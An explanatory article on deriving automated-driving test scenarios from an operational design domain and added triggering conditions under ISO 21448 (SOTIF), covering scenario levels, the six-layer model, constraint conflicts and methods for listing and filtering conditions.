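# Building test scenarios for automated driving from an operational design domain and a triggering condition

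## What are an operational design domain, a triggering condition and a scenario?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driving. Before the vehicle goes on the road, its developers have to show that it behaves safely in the traffic, weather and light it will meet. Much of their evidence comes from scenarios, which are short stretches of driving that engineers describe and then run in a simulator or on a test track. One way to build scenarios is to start from the system's operational design domain, the conditions for which the developers designed it. The engineers add one condition that might disrupt the system, such as fog, and compare the outcome with the same drive without it. If the added condition causes dangerous behaviour, it is a triggering condition.

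### Crashes without a broken part

A car can crash even when every part of it works. Suppose a camera-guided car enters a fog bank at motorway speed. The camera meets its specification, the software runs without an error and the brakes respond at once. But the lorry ahead appears in the camera image too late, and the car hits it.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating crashes that may fit this description. It opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2024, and its later summary lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency found that in several of them the system had lost track of a vehicle in its path or had never detected it. In a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information about a "potential failure" to detect poor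 visibility and alert the driver in time. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on an attentive driver, so it is not an ADS in the sense used here, but the safety question is the same.

Vehicle engineers divide such questions between two international standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in the electrical and electronic system, such as a failed chip or a software bug. Engineers who apply it assume that the function is safe as long as it works as intended. ISO 21448 covers cases where that assumption fails. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These are weaknesses in what the developers specified or in what the technology can do. For example, the system may misperceive its surroundings, handle variations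 in sensor input poorly, or make a decision that people around it did not expect. According to ISO, systems that use machine learning are especially prone to these problems.

The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is not perfectly sharp. ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be seen as a kind of systematic fault, but keeps the two apart because their remedies differ. Both standards cover weather. Rain that gets into a connector and shorts it falls under ISO 26262, while rain that blurs the view of a working camera falls under ISO 21448. A separate standard covers attacks by hackers.

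The first edition of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is still in force in late 2026. It replaced a preliminary 2019 specification and widened the scope to all levels of driving automation. ISO is revising it, but as of 3 July 2026 had only begun to study a working draft.

### The domain

ISO defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which developers intend a particular driving automation system to work. They can concern place, time and environment, as well as the system itself, such as its speed or sensor range. Only vehicles at Level 5, the highest on the usual scale of driving automation, have an unlimited ODD. Engineers have several schemes for sorting an ODD's contents into layers, but a plain list is enough to start with.

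*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) gives a good example of an operational design domain, for software that plans a car's path on German motorways. The domain includes only divided motorways with a surface of asphalt or concrete slabs and a bank angle of at most 8 degrees. All vehicles drive forwards, and there are no pedestrians or bicycles. The air temperature is between −20 and +50 °C, the wind stays below about 74 km/h, and the road's friction coefficient is between 0.15, about the grip of ice, and 1.2. Speed limits go up to 130 km/h.

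The list contains no limit on visibility, so this domain includes fog thick enough to hide the next car. If developers find that their vehicle cannot cope with such fog, they must either improve the vehicle or exclude the fog from the domain.

### Scenes and scenarios

An operational design domain is a set of conditions and contains no events. Events are part of a scenario, which describes how several scenes follow one another in time. ISO defines a scene as a snapshot of the environment, including the scenery, the moving elements, the actors' and observers' representations of themselves, and the relationships among all of these. Actions and events influence the course of a scenario. For example, the ego vehicle (the vehicle under test) switches on its hazard lights, or a tree falls across the road 50 m ahead. A scenario also includes goals, such as staying between the lane markings, and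 values, such as putting the safety of pedestrians before avoiding damage to property.

ISO notes that only a simulator can hold a complete and correct scene. On a real road, the vehicle relies on what its sensors deliver, which is an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth". The car in the fog bank crashed because this projection differed from the actual scene.

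Engineers write scenarios at three levels of detail, a scheme that goes back to Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. They wanted an alternative to proving safety by sheer distance driven, which they considered too expensive for highly automated vehicles. They also saw that different stages of development make contradictory demands on a scenario. Experts who look for hazards at the start need plain language, and a simulator needs exact numbers. A functional scenario is therefore a description in words, a logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter one value. *SceML* (2021), a paper on a graphical tool for modelling scenarios, has a compact example:

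| Level | Form | A right turn with a crossing bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Words | At an intersection the ego vehicle turns right while a bicycle crosses the street |
| Logical | Ranges | Lane width 2.5–3.5 m, ego speed 1.0–2.0 m/s, bicycle speed 0.8–1.2 m/s |
| Concrete | Single values | Lane width 3.0 m, ego speed 1.3 m/s, bicycle speed 1.0 m/s |

Engineers turn a scenario described in words into parameter ranges by converting every word into a parameter or a relation between parameters. In Menzel and colleagues' running example, a car follows a truck round a motorway curve. "Curve" becomes a radius, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. Engineers can also assign probabilities to the ranges or link one range to another, since tight curves and wide lanes may occur together.

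Choosing specific values from the ranges is easy, but it multiplies the number of scenarios to test. If a tester samples the bicycle example in steps of 0.1, the three ranges give 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 concrete scenarios, and steps of 0.05 give 3,969. A realistic scenario has many more than three parameters. Only concrete scenarios can run as tests, and the tester also has to specify the behaviour expected of the vehicle, because otherwise the test has no criterion for passing or failing.

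Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, turned these verbal definitions into mathematics. If T is a span of time and S the set of all scenes, a concrete scenario is a piecewise continuous function C: T → S, which assigns a scene to every moment. Their example has a single actor, so that a scene is just four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The actor starts at (−50, 100) and moves with the constant velocity (10, −5) for 20 units of time:

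C(t) = (−50 + 10t, 100 − 5t, 10, −5)

A function like this records a drive from beginning to end, and a tester cannot write it down beforehand, because the vehicle under test chooses its own path. Neurohr and colleagues therefore separate the finished record from the specification that comes before it. In the specification the tester fixes the starting scene and leaves the movement to models of the vehicles involved. If the models are deterministic, exactly one drive follows. A logical scenario is then a function too, one that turns each choice of parameter values into a concrete scenario. (They also describe a fourth level, the abstract scenario, which lies between functional and logical and consists of formal constraints on what may happen.)

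### From insufficiency to harm

ISO 21448 models how a vehicle with no fault can come to hurt someone. Conrad and Schildbach give an example that fits this model well. A car has a system that keeps it in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle in front. The system's forward radar has a field of view that is too narrow for curves, but most of the time the system works as its developers intended. When the car comes up behind a slower one on a curved road, the chain of events is as follows.

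1. There is a functional insufficiency, here the radar's narrow view. It has been in the car since the design stage. ISO calls a technical limit of this kind a performance insufficiency. The other kind is an insufficiency of specification, for example a distance rule with a gap in it that lets the car drive too close to the one in front.
2. A triggering condition activates the insufficiency. Here it is the slower car ahead in the lane on a curve, which the radar detects late.
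3. The result is hazardous behaviour of the vehicle as a whole: it brakes too late.
4. The hazardous behaviour creates a hazard, which ISO defines as a potential source of harm. A car that is closing on the traffic ahead with too little room to stop is such a source.
5. The hazard becomes a hazardous event when the scenario contains the conditions in which it can do harm. In this case somebody is in the way.
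6. Harm follows if nobody brings the event under control. The car runs into the back of the slower one, and people are hurt.

*Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) places the first link in the chain, the insufficiency, at design time and all later links at run time. Testers look for triggering conditions because an insufficiency can go unnoticed through years of driving until the right condition occurs.

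In the radar case, the slower car both triggers the late braking and is the object the ego vehicle hits. The trigger and the object hit can also be different. In ISO's example, an emergency-braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes unnecessarily. The triggering condition is the set of circumstances that make the sign look like a vehicle, while harm depends on something else, such as a second car following close behind. A test that checked only for collisions would miss the perception fault whenever the road behind was empty.

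Whether hazardous behaviour leads to harm depends on who can intervene. The system in the radar example is a Level 2 function, so the driver must watch the road and could brake in time. A driver who has fallen asleep makes harm more likely, but ISO does not count the sleep as a triggering condition because it does not contribute to the system's late braking. ISO does treat misuse as a potential triggering condition when it helps cause the hazardous behaviour, as when a driver uses a motorway function in town and it misses a stop sign.

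Neurohr points out that the model is a linear sequence of events, which suits experts who reason about cases in words but causes problems when engineers try to assign probabilities to it.

### What "triggering" means

In ISO's formal definition, a triggering condition is something particular in a scenario that sets off a reaction in the system, and this reaction contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO also includes reactions that leave the system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse.

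Whether something is a triggering condition depends on the system, because it has to activate an insufficiency that the system has. Fog may be a triggering condition for a car that steers by camera alone but not for one with a good radar, and the slower vehicle on the curve is a triggering condition only for the car with the narrow radar. Fog, glare, gravel and potholes are therefore candidates, which ISO calls "potential" triggering conditions until someone has established that they can set off the reaction in the system at hand.

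The singular "condition" is also misleading. ISO notes that triggering may involve several conditions, which can build up gradually. In the radar example, the failure depends on both the curve and the slower car. The radar would have detected the car on a straight road, and there would have been nothing to detect on an empty curve. Whether an engineer counts this as one condition or two depends on what the scenario already contained. If the road was curved from the start, the slower car is the only addition.

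Insufficiencies can also combine. ISO calls a weakness in one component a multiple-point functional insufficiency if it leads to hazardous behaviour only together with weaknesses in other components. In one of ISO's examples, a motorway assistant has a flaw in its sensing and another in the camera that monitors the driver. One condition sends the car along a wrong path, and a different condition stops the camera from noticing that the driver is inattentive. Harm can occur only when both conditions are present and the driver is inattentive.

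### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

The scenarios in a domain fall into four classes, depending on whether the developers know of them and whether they lead the vehicle to behave hazardously. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list these classes and describe the goal of SOTIF work as reducing the risk in the two hazardous ones. The unknown hazardous class is more troublesome because developers cannot fix a weakness they have not found.

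The radar car shows how a scenario can move between classes. Until someone thinks of slow traffic on curves, that scenario is unknown and hazardous. A test that reveals it makes it known and hazardous. If the developers then fit a radar with a wider view and the car passes the same test, the scenario is known and no longer hazardous. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) observes that the classification depends on the system as much as on the scenario, so the same scenario can be in different classes for two different cars.

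It is hard to tell how far the unknown hazardous class has shrunk. ISO 21448 requires the chance of encountering a scenario in this class to be sufficiently small, but Birkemeyer and colleagues found no measure of the class's size in the standard and no technique for generating scenarios that would reveal its members. They then reviewed 159 papers on scenario generation and concluded that existing techniques did not produce scenarios that met the standard's requirements.

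## How does a domain plus one condition become a test scenario?

In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2022) describe a method for building such scenarios for both driver-assistance systems (ADAS) and ADS. They illustrate it with a small example using SPIDER, a mobile robot that their institute in Graz developed for testing driving functions. SPIDER's only task in the example is to brake before it hits something.

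### The ten blocks of the method

1. Function description. The engineers write down what the function does and which parts it uses. The robot carries a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, at each of its four corners, so that at least two of them see every point around it. Software merges their data into an occupancy grid, which is a map of the places where something stands, and applies the emergency brake when an object enters a danger zone. The zone extends as far as the RSS distance, the minimum safe gap that the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula gives from speed, response time, acceleration and braking. The robot does not steer around obstacles, and no human stands by to take over.
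2. Operational design domain. The robot drives at constant speed along a one-way road. A static object stands in its path at the end of the road, the weather is clear and the asphalt is dry.
3. List of triggering conditions. The group keeps a database of potential triggering conditions in the form of a tree. Environmental conditions branch into weather and illumination, weather branches into rain, snow, fog and others, and each of these has a light, a medium and a heavy form.
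4. Relevant scenarios. The engineers combine the domain with those conditions from the list that make sense in it. In the first round they add only one condition at a time.
5. Hazard identification. The engineers borrow the hazard analysis of functional safety but leave out the integrity levels with which ISO 26262 grades each hazard. They name two hazards for the robot: it hits the object because it cannot stop in time, or it brakes for an object that does not exist.
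6. Qualitative analysis. Before any test, developers and other experts discuss how each condition could affect the function. They go through it in order, from the raw sensor data to the algorithms that find objects, the decision to brake and the brake itself. Snow, for example, can put ghost points into the lidar data, so that the robot brakes for nothing. For each condition the experts estimate how severe the effect would be and how often the condition occurs, and they note a possible remedy.
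7. Testing and evaluation. The engineers choose measures of performance, record how the function does in the nominal scenario and set limits on what they will accept. One such measure is time to collision, the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. At 50 km/h an object 50 m ahead is 3.6 seconds away. They then test the function with the added conditions and check whether the results stay within the limits.
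8. Modification. If the results fall outside the limits, the engineers improve the function. They might add a different type of sensor, such as radar, or an instrument that measures the fog. They stop when a further reduction of the risk would no longer be worth the effort.
9. Residual risk. The engineers estimate the remaining risk from the severity of the harm and the probability that it occurs. The probability is the harder part, because the frequency of a condition differs from country to country and the figures may not be public.
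10. Safety argument. The test reports, the improvements and the remaining risks go into a written argument that the function is safe enough.

Expósito Jiménez and colleagues present all this as a brief basis for a more mature method and report no test runs. They describe the analysis in block 6 in the most detail.

### The nominal scenario and what a condition changes

Blocks 2 to 4 contain the construction itself. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues describe it in words, but it fits on one line:

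Sᵢ = S₀ with cᵢ applied

Here S₀ is the nominal scenario, cᵢ is one potential triggering condition from the list, and Sᵢ is the resulting single-condition scenario. S₀ can be thought of as a list of parameter values, of which the condition overwrites only a few.

To add heavy rain, which the group defines as more than 7.6 mm an hour, the tester raises the rain rate from zero to a value above 7.6 and leaves the road, the object and the robot's speed unchanged. The friction of the asphalt also has to fall. If the tester changes only the rain rate and the simulator does not lower the friction by itself, the robot brakes as if the road were dry, and the test misses the main hazard that rain creates for braking. The tester therefore needs to know every parameter that a condition affects.

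An inventory of parameters helps with this, and a common one is the six-layer model. It comes from PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway scenarios. Earlier versions had four or five layers, and researchers renamed layers and moved objects between them until the versions contradicted one another. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, settled on one set of definitions and extended the model to towns. They compare it to a board game in which the first three layers are the board, the fourth holds the pieces and their moves, and the last two influence everything on the board.

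The table gives one potential triggering condition for each layer. These examples come from Zhu's *Systematic Approach towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), a dissertation written in collaboration with Volkswagen.

| Layer | Contents | Potential triggering condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, permanent signs, traffic lights | Faded lane markings |
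| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, guardrails, street lamps | Tree branch over the lane |
| 3. Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, covered markings | Sticker covering part of a traffic sign |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles and pedestrians (moving or not), animals | Group of birds on the road |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Light, precipitation, wind, wet or icy road | Snow covering the road |
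| 6. Digital information | State of traffic lights, radio messages between vehicles | Wi-Fi interfering with those messages |

Some objects change layer when their state changes. A tree belongs to layer 4 while it is falling and to layer 3 once it lies on the road. A traffic light is in layer 1, but its current colour is in layer 6. The model covers only what is physically there, so the tester has to add goals and the vehicle's expected behaviour separately.

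### Which nominal scenario?

Once filled in, the six layers describe one specific stretch of road with specific traffic and weather. Block 2 in Expósito Jiménez and colleagues is such a description. They call it the operational design domain, but it is in effect a single nominal scenario.

A real domain is far larger. Conrad and Schildbach's motorway domain, for example, covers wide ranges of temperature and friction, and any traffic a German motorway may carry. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every driving situation inside a domain. An engineer applying the method to a real domain must therefore pick S₀ from an enormous number of candidates. The formula does not show this choice, even though the choice can affect the test result.

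Zhu gives an invented example in which an automated car handles three nominal scenarios without trouble: turning right at a junction, approaching a pedestrian crossing and following another vehicle. The testers then add each of three conditions to each scenario: a roadworks beacon, a halted vehicle with its hazard lights on and a cyclist at the edge of the road. The car fails in only two of the nine combinations, when it meets the beacon or the cyclist during the right turn, because it detects small objects late and gets close to them sooner when turning. A team that had used only the car-following scenario as its baseline would have concluded that beacons were harmless.

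Zhu keeps one catalogue of nominal scenarios and another of conditions, and labels each test scenario with its nominal scenario and its condition. She calls this approach combination-based and counts the method of Expósito Jiménez and colleagues as an instance of it. The alternative is to start from the condition and invent a scenario around it. Zhu sees a practical advantage for manufacturers in having two catalogues, because different teams can work on them at the same time. EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles already require tests in nominal scenarios, so manufacturers need the nominal catalogue anyway. In her process, the car must pass every nominal scenario before engineers add a condition. If it fails one, they go back to the design.

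The catalogues grow large but remain manageable. Zhu supposes 5,000 nominal scenarios and 100 conditions, each of which fits 50 of the scenarios. That makes 5,000 combinations, or 10,000 test cases with the nominal scenarios included. A team that can do a million test runs in each round of development could then run every case 100 times with different values. The estimate depends heavily on how many scenarios each condition fits. If every condition fitted all 5,000, there would be 500,000 combinations, and a million runs would allow about two per case.

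### From words to numbers

The list of conditions contains phrases such as "heavy snow", but a simulator needs numbers. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite*, Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023) add triggering conditions to SCENIUS, scenario-testing software from the engineering company AVL. They convert the phrases into scenario constraints, each with a measurable parameter, a type of limit (such as a maximum or a minimum) and a value. In its simplest form, heavy snow is a single constraint: visibility, maximum, 500 m.

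A finer version of heavy snow also limits the light and the grip of the road. The group uses it to show what happens when a tester selects heavy snow and night together:

| Parameter | Heavy snow | Night | Heavy snow at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | At most 500 m | No constraint | At most 500 m |
| Illuminance | 1 to 2,000 lux | Below 1 lux | Below 1 lux |
| Road friction | Factor of 0.8 | No constraint | Factor of 0.8 |

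Both conditions constrain the illuminance, but one requires at least 1 lux and the other requires less than 1 lux. When constraints conflict like this, the group uses the most limiting value, so the night value replaces the snow value.

The rule is easy to apply when everyone agrees which value is worse. If one condition cuts visibility to 500 m and another to 200 m, the scenario gets 200 m. Light levels are harder to rank because darkness limits a camera, but a lidar supplies its own light, and a low sun can also give a camera too much light. The tester therefore has to decide what "most limiting" means for the sensors in use. The rule also keeps only one of the two values, so snow falling through fog makes simulated visibility no worse than the fog alone.

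The friction value also needs care, because it can be read in two ways that would give very different results in a braking test. The group gives a "reduction factor" of 0.8, which most readers will take as a multiplier. A dry road's friction coefficient of 0.9 would then drop to 0.72. If the factor meant a reduction by 80 per cent, the coefficient would drop to 0.18, close to the value for ice in Conrad and Schildbach's domain.

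Even this research group does not always define a term with the same numbers. The robot paper defines heavy snow as visibility below 500 m together with precipitation above 5 mm an hour, with no condition on light or friction. A claim that a vehicle "copes with heavy snow" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the constraints. The 500 m in the tool-suite paper comes from BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a British specification. BSI withdrew it in March 2025, after its content had been used in an international standard, ISO 34503. Its replacement, BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025), explains how to apply that standard.

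A constraint usually gives a range, so adding a named condition to a concrete nominal scenario produces a logical scenario. Visibilities of 450 m and 20 m both satisfy the constraint for heavy snow, but at town speed the first would hardly affect a car and the second might put it in serious danger. The tester therefore has to sample the range. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues see a benefit in this, because comparing many samples with the nominal result shows at what value the condition begins to matter. If the function performs worse beyond some value, the condition is no longer just a potential triggering condition.

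All of this works only if the simulated sensors respond to the numbers. Realistic sensor models are hard to build and need a lot of computing power. Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, instead alter the sensor data directly. They shorten a lidar's range by deleting every point beyond a chosen distance, and make it less accurate by adding noise. For a test to represent snow, the tester must degrade all the sensors at once and with the same degree of realism. Otherwise the car might steer by camera images that the snow hasn't affected.

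### Adding a jaywalker

Snow and darkness change parameters that every scenario already has. Even a clear day has a precipitation rate of zero. But changing the rain, light or friction cannot produce a pedestrian who steps into the road against the rules, and the robot's nominal scenario contains no pedestrian whose behaviour a tester could change.

To include a jaywalker, the tester has to add a new actor. In the notation of Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, each actor has four numbers for position and velocity, so the jaywalker adds four numbers to every scene. "With cᵢ applied" must therefore cover adding parameters to S₀ as well as overwriting existing values. The new numbers also have to fit the ego vehicle's movement, because a pedestrian who crosses 300 m ahead, or just after the car has passed, doesn't affect the drive.

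Zhu arrived at a classification that covers both cases by examining 19 examples from experts and the literature. She calls them difficult environmental conditions, which are triggering conditions without the cases of misuse, and distinguishes three types:

| Type | Parts of the description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence of a factor | Factor, affected function | Faded lane markings (sensing) |
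| Behaviour of a factor | Factor, behaviour, affected function | Child jumps out from behind a car (planning) |
| Interaction among factors | Factor, action, other factor, affected function | School bus blocks the road (planning) |

The jaywalker counts as a behaviour. "Interaction" here means that one thing acts on another, as when the bus blocks the road. It does not imply that two conditions are worse together than their separate effects would suggest.

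A description can also include attributes, times and places, and sometimes needs them to be useful. If a camera misses a pedestrian because he wears a dark jacket at night, an entry that reads "pedestrian" would not help anyone reproduce the failure. Zhu records only the first function to go wrong as the affected function. For example, if a car brakes hard for a plastic bag that it did not recognise, the entry names sensing. The planning software could have changed lanes instead, but it would probably not have made a bad decision if the bag had been correctly recognised.

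Zhu injects a condition into a nominal scenario at the three levels of detail that Menzel and colleagues introduced. At the functional level, where scenarios are described in words, she checks that the condition fits the scenario. The scenario must already contain the setting that the condition needs, and the other road users must be able to carry on as before. For instance, a car driving on the markings between two lanes does not fit a road with a single lane. At the logical level, she identifies the parameters that the condition adds and their possible ranges. At the concrete level, she picks values for these parameters.

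Most of the work is at the logical level, as one of Zhu's examples shows. In the nominal scenario, the ego vehicle follows another car along a straight town road with one lane in each direction. The triggering condition is an oncoming car that enters the ego vehicle's lane to overtake a halted vehicle. Zhu places the halted vehicle at the 120 m mark in the opposite lane and has the oncoming car pull out at the 150 m mark. The lead car must have passed that point by then, or it would have to react, which would change the nominal scenario.

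The lead car starts at the 120 m mark and drives at 30 km/h, so it needs 3.6 seconds to reach the 150 m mark. The oncoming car must take longer than that. If it starts at position s (in metres), it has s − 150 metres to cover, and its speed v in metres per second has to satisfy

v < (s − 150) / 3.6

From the 190 m mark it can therefore drive at no more than about 11.1 m/s (40 km/h). From the 210 m mark the formula would allow 16.7 m/s, but the scenario caps speeds at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). Zhu chose three pairs of position and speed at or within these limits: 190 m with 9 m/s, 190 m with 11.11 m/s and 210 m with 11.11 m/s. When she ran them in a simulator, whether the ego vehicle stopped in time depended on these small differences.

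Deriving the ranges for the overtaking car takes much more effort than adding heavy snow. A weather constraint from a standard can be added unchanged to thousands of nominal scenarios, but the ranges hold for one road and one lead car, so a different baseline requires a new calculation. Zhu did the checks and the derivation by hand, and expects industrial-size catalogues to need automation.

### Crossing the domain with required behaviours

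The robot has only one thing to do, so nobody needs to ask which of its abilities a scenario tests. For a lorry that merges, changes lanes and docks at a depot, that question matters. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, argue that a domain states where a vehicle may drive but not what it must be able to do there. The three work at Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving lorries. They list 21 required behaviours: eight for motorways, such as lane keeping and merging, eight for towns and five for depots. They then cross the list with the six layers:

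S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω, with ω ∈ Ω₁ × … × Ω₆

In this formula, b is one of the behaviours. Each Ω is the set of possible settings for one layer, and ω is a choice of one setting from each of the six sets. The sign ⊗ means the vehicle must perform the behaviour under those settings. The result is a family of scenarios with conditions for starting the test and criteria for passing it.

In the paper's worked example, the behaviour is a lane change on a three-lane motorway. It is raining at night, the friction coefficient is 0.6, and another vehicle cuts into the target lane with a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. To pass the test, the ego vehicle must keep a minimum gap, stay below a limit on sideways acceleration and be centred in its new lane within three seconds.

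This scheme makes it much harder to overlook a whole class of driving tasks, but it also produces a great many scenarios. Only ten settings per layer would give a million settings of the domain and 21 million pairs of behaviour and setting. Many of these pairs would be absurd, such as docking at a loading bay in the middle of a motorway, and the formula does not remove them. Shinde and colleagues describe their list as illustrative and incomplete, and leave a measure of how well a set of tests covers it to future work.

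The worked example also has no nominal counterpart. Rain, darkness, low friction and the other vehicle are all introduced together, so engineers could not tell from a failed lane change which of them was responsible. Shinde and colleagues also tighten the pass criteria, raising the minimum gap in rain at night by 20 per cent in their illustration. If the limit were 2 seconds in good conditions, it would be 2.4 seconds in rain at night, and a vehicle that kept a gap of 2.2 seconds in both tests would pass the first and fail the second. The stricter limit makes sense as a safety requirement, but a tester who wants to know whether the rain changed the vehicle's behaviour has to compare the measured gaps as well as the pass or fail results.

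The two approaches can be combined. A tester can choose a behaviour b and an ordinary setting ω₀, such as a lane change on a dry motorway in daylight, and use b ⊗ ω₀ as the nominal scenario S₀. Replacing only the rain-related values then gives a single-condition scenario with an explicit baseline. The tester must still judge what belongs to the baseline and what counts as a condition. For example, another vehicle cutting in would be a condition in Zhu's catalogue, but Shinde and colleagues list the response to a cut-in among the behaviours that the automated vehicle must master, which makes the cut-in part of the baseline.

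## How is the list of conditions drawn up and cut down for a given domain?

Engineers need a list of candidate conditions before they can add one to a nominal scenario. They can take candidates from a published classification of driving conditions, from experts who work through a scenario, or from recordings of real drives. Many candidates will be irrelevant to the vehicle at hand, so the engineers then shorten the list. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues write in one sentence that they keep only the conditions that make sense for the defined domain, but they do not explain how to decide which ones do.

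### Classifications

The group built its tree of conditions from the classifications in Annex C of ISO 21448 and the British specification from BSI, whose content has since gone into ISO 34503. The tree runs from environmental conditions down to entries as specific as heavy snow, because the group hopes a wider variety of situations will reveal more weaknesses.

Cutting one branch from a tree of conditions quickly removes everything below it, but some of those conditions may still matter. For a robot that works only in an underground depot, an engineer could cut "weather" and remove rain, snow and fog in all their intensities at once. But lorries can carry snow into the depot on their roofs, and it may slide off in front of the robot. The engineer might overlook this with snow no longer on the list.

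A domain taxonomy consists mostly of things, such as vehicles and traffic lights, which are rarely triggering conditions on their own. Zhu therefore takes her nouns from the domain taxonomy and adds words for behaviour, attributes and position. For example, "vehicle", "leading" and "reverse" together describe a car ahead that starts to back up. Because the conditions and the domain share a vocabulary, engineers can see which parts of the domain have no conditions yet. A condition that matches nothing in the domain may be irrelevant, or the developers may have forgotten something when they specified the domain.

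### Experts

Zhu developed Scenario-based Hazard and Fault Analysis to draw conditions out of experts systematically. The method has three steps, which she illustrates with a drive in Hamburg. The ego vehicle passes a cyclist who has paused at the edge of the lane, while cars approach in the opposite direction and another follows behind.

1. The experts describe what the ego vehicle should do, here keep its lane and its speed. They also list everything relevant in the scene, layer by layer.
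2. They work out how the vehicle could get this wrong, using guide words such as "too late", "too little" and "falsified". A falsified "keep speed" could be a sudden halt, which is hazardous because of the car behind.
3. They draw a grid for each hazardous manoeuvre, with the elements of the scene on one side and the stages of the driving system on the other. In each cell they consider whether that element could cause the manoeuvre through that stage.

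The grid produced several candidate triggering conditions for the sudden halt. A slope in the road can make a radar detect objects that do not exist. If the cyclist touches a bicycle rack, the software may fail to separate the two. The planning software could also misread a hand gesture as a sign that the cyclist is about to move back into the lane.

Sixteen developers and test engineers tried the method in four workshops, using ten scenarios selected from 192 minutes of video. They identified 122 conditions, most of which affect sensing. Sixty involve dynamic objects such as vehicles and pedestrians, and only five involve digital information. Zhu notes that the experts' backgrounds may partly explain this distribution.

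For comparison, the experts in the last workshop also filled in a grid without any scenario. The dissertation lists 43 conditions from this session, which was planned to take 20 minutes, and 20 from the scenario that the same group analysed. Zhu does not discuss the difference. The experts had already practised by then, and a count doesn't measure quality, but the result suggests that the grid may account for many of the conditions the method finds. Some participants also found the preparation laborious for simple situations.

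An older alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which ISO 21448 recommends for finding triggering conditions. Engineers model the system as a set of controllers that send commands, identify which commands would be unsafe, and look for their causes. Zhu objects that the search for causes has too little structure. A controller might fail to send a command to slow down for so many reasons that the experts end up brainstorming.

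A German study that used STPA, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), also gives one of the few published figures on how much a filter removes. The analysis produced 103 scenarios, of which 55 had causes that could involve triggering conditions. The filter mainly removed faults and failures in control units or communication networks. Removing these is relatively safe because engineers still deal with them as hazards under ISO 26262.

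### Driving data

Experts can only list the conditions they think of, so Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, start from recorded scenes. They use a Bayesian network, which links variables by probabilities, to connect features of a scene with failures of perception. Statistical hypothesis tests help them select scenes for closer study, including some that experts might not have thought of. Experts examine these scenes and name conditions that might be responsible for the failures. The researchers then add those conditions to the network and test it again.

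Zhu uses a different kind of recording, from Volkswagen's test drives in Hamburg. She collected moments when the safety driver had to take over and wrote software that reconstructs them as scenarios for a simulator. In one, the car was turning left and failed to give way to a cyclist, although it had detected the cyclist correctly. The car's perception system had listed 163 objects around it, but only three mattered for the scenario: two cyclists and the vehicle behind.

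The software selects objects by their lane, speed and distance. It always keeps the vehicle directly behind, even though German traffic rules do not require a driver to pay special attention to it. Without that vehicle, a test could not reveal that sudden braking might cause a rear-end collision. The software outputs only a scenario, so developers still have to work out which condition in it caused the problem.

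### Four tests of relevance

"Makes sense for the domain" can be split into four tests. No source cited so far presents them as one procedure, so their names and order are a proposal.

- Occurrence: can the condition occur in the domain?
- Fit: is it compatible with the road and the road users in the nominal scenario?
- Path: does a path lead from the condition to a sensor, an algorithm or an actuator that this function uses?
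- Coverage: does a more severe condition on the list already cover it?

The occurrence test has to be about the real place where the vehicle will drive. The robot's domain is described as having clear weather and dry asphalt, and a literal reading would rule out snow, fog and rain. Yet these are the conditions that Expósito Jiménez and colleagues add. Clear weather is their baseline, and the robot could still meet snow on that road. (Whether to test conditions that developers have deliberately excluded from a domain is a separate question.)

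The path test is needed because a triggering condition has to activate a weakness that the system has, as the slower car on the curve did in Conrad and Schildbach's radar example. Zhu's catalogue helps with this test because each entry records the affected function. If an entry names only lane-marking detection, and the vehicle doesn't detect lane markings, the entry is a candidate for removal.

The coverage test is the weakest of the four. It assumes that engineers can rank conditions by severity, but Zhu points out that difficult conditions are not necessarily extreme ones. For example, a car might recognise dense fog and slow to walking pace, but fail to recognise moderate fog and drive on at full speed, which would make moderate fog more dangerous. Giving a "covered" condition fewer test runs is safer than removing it.

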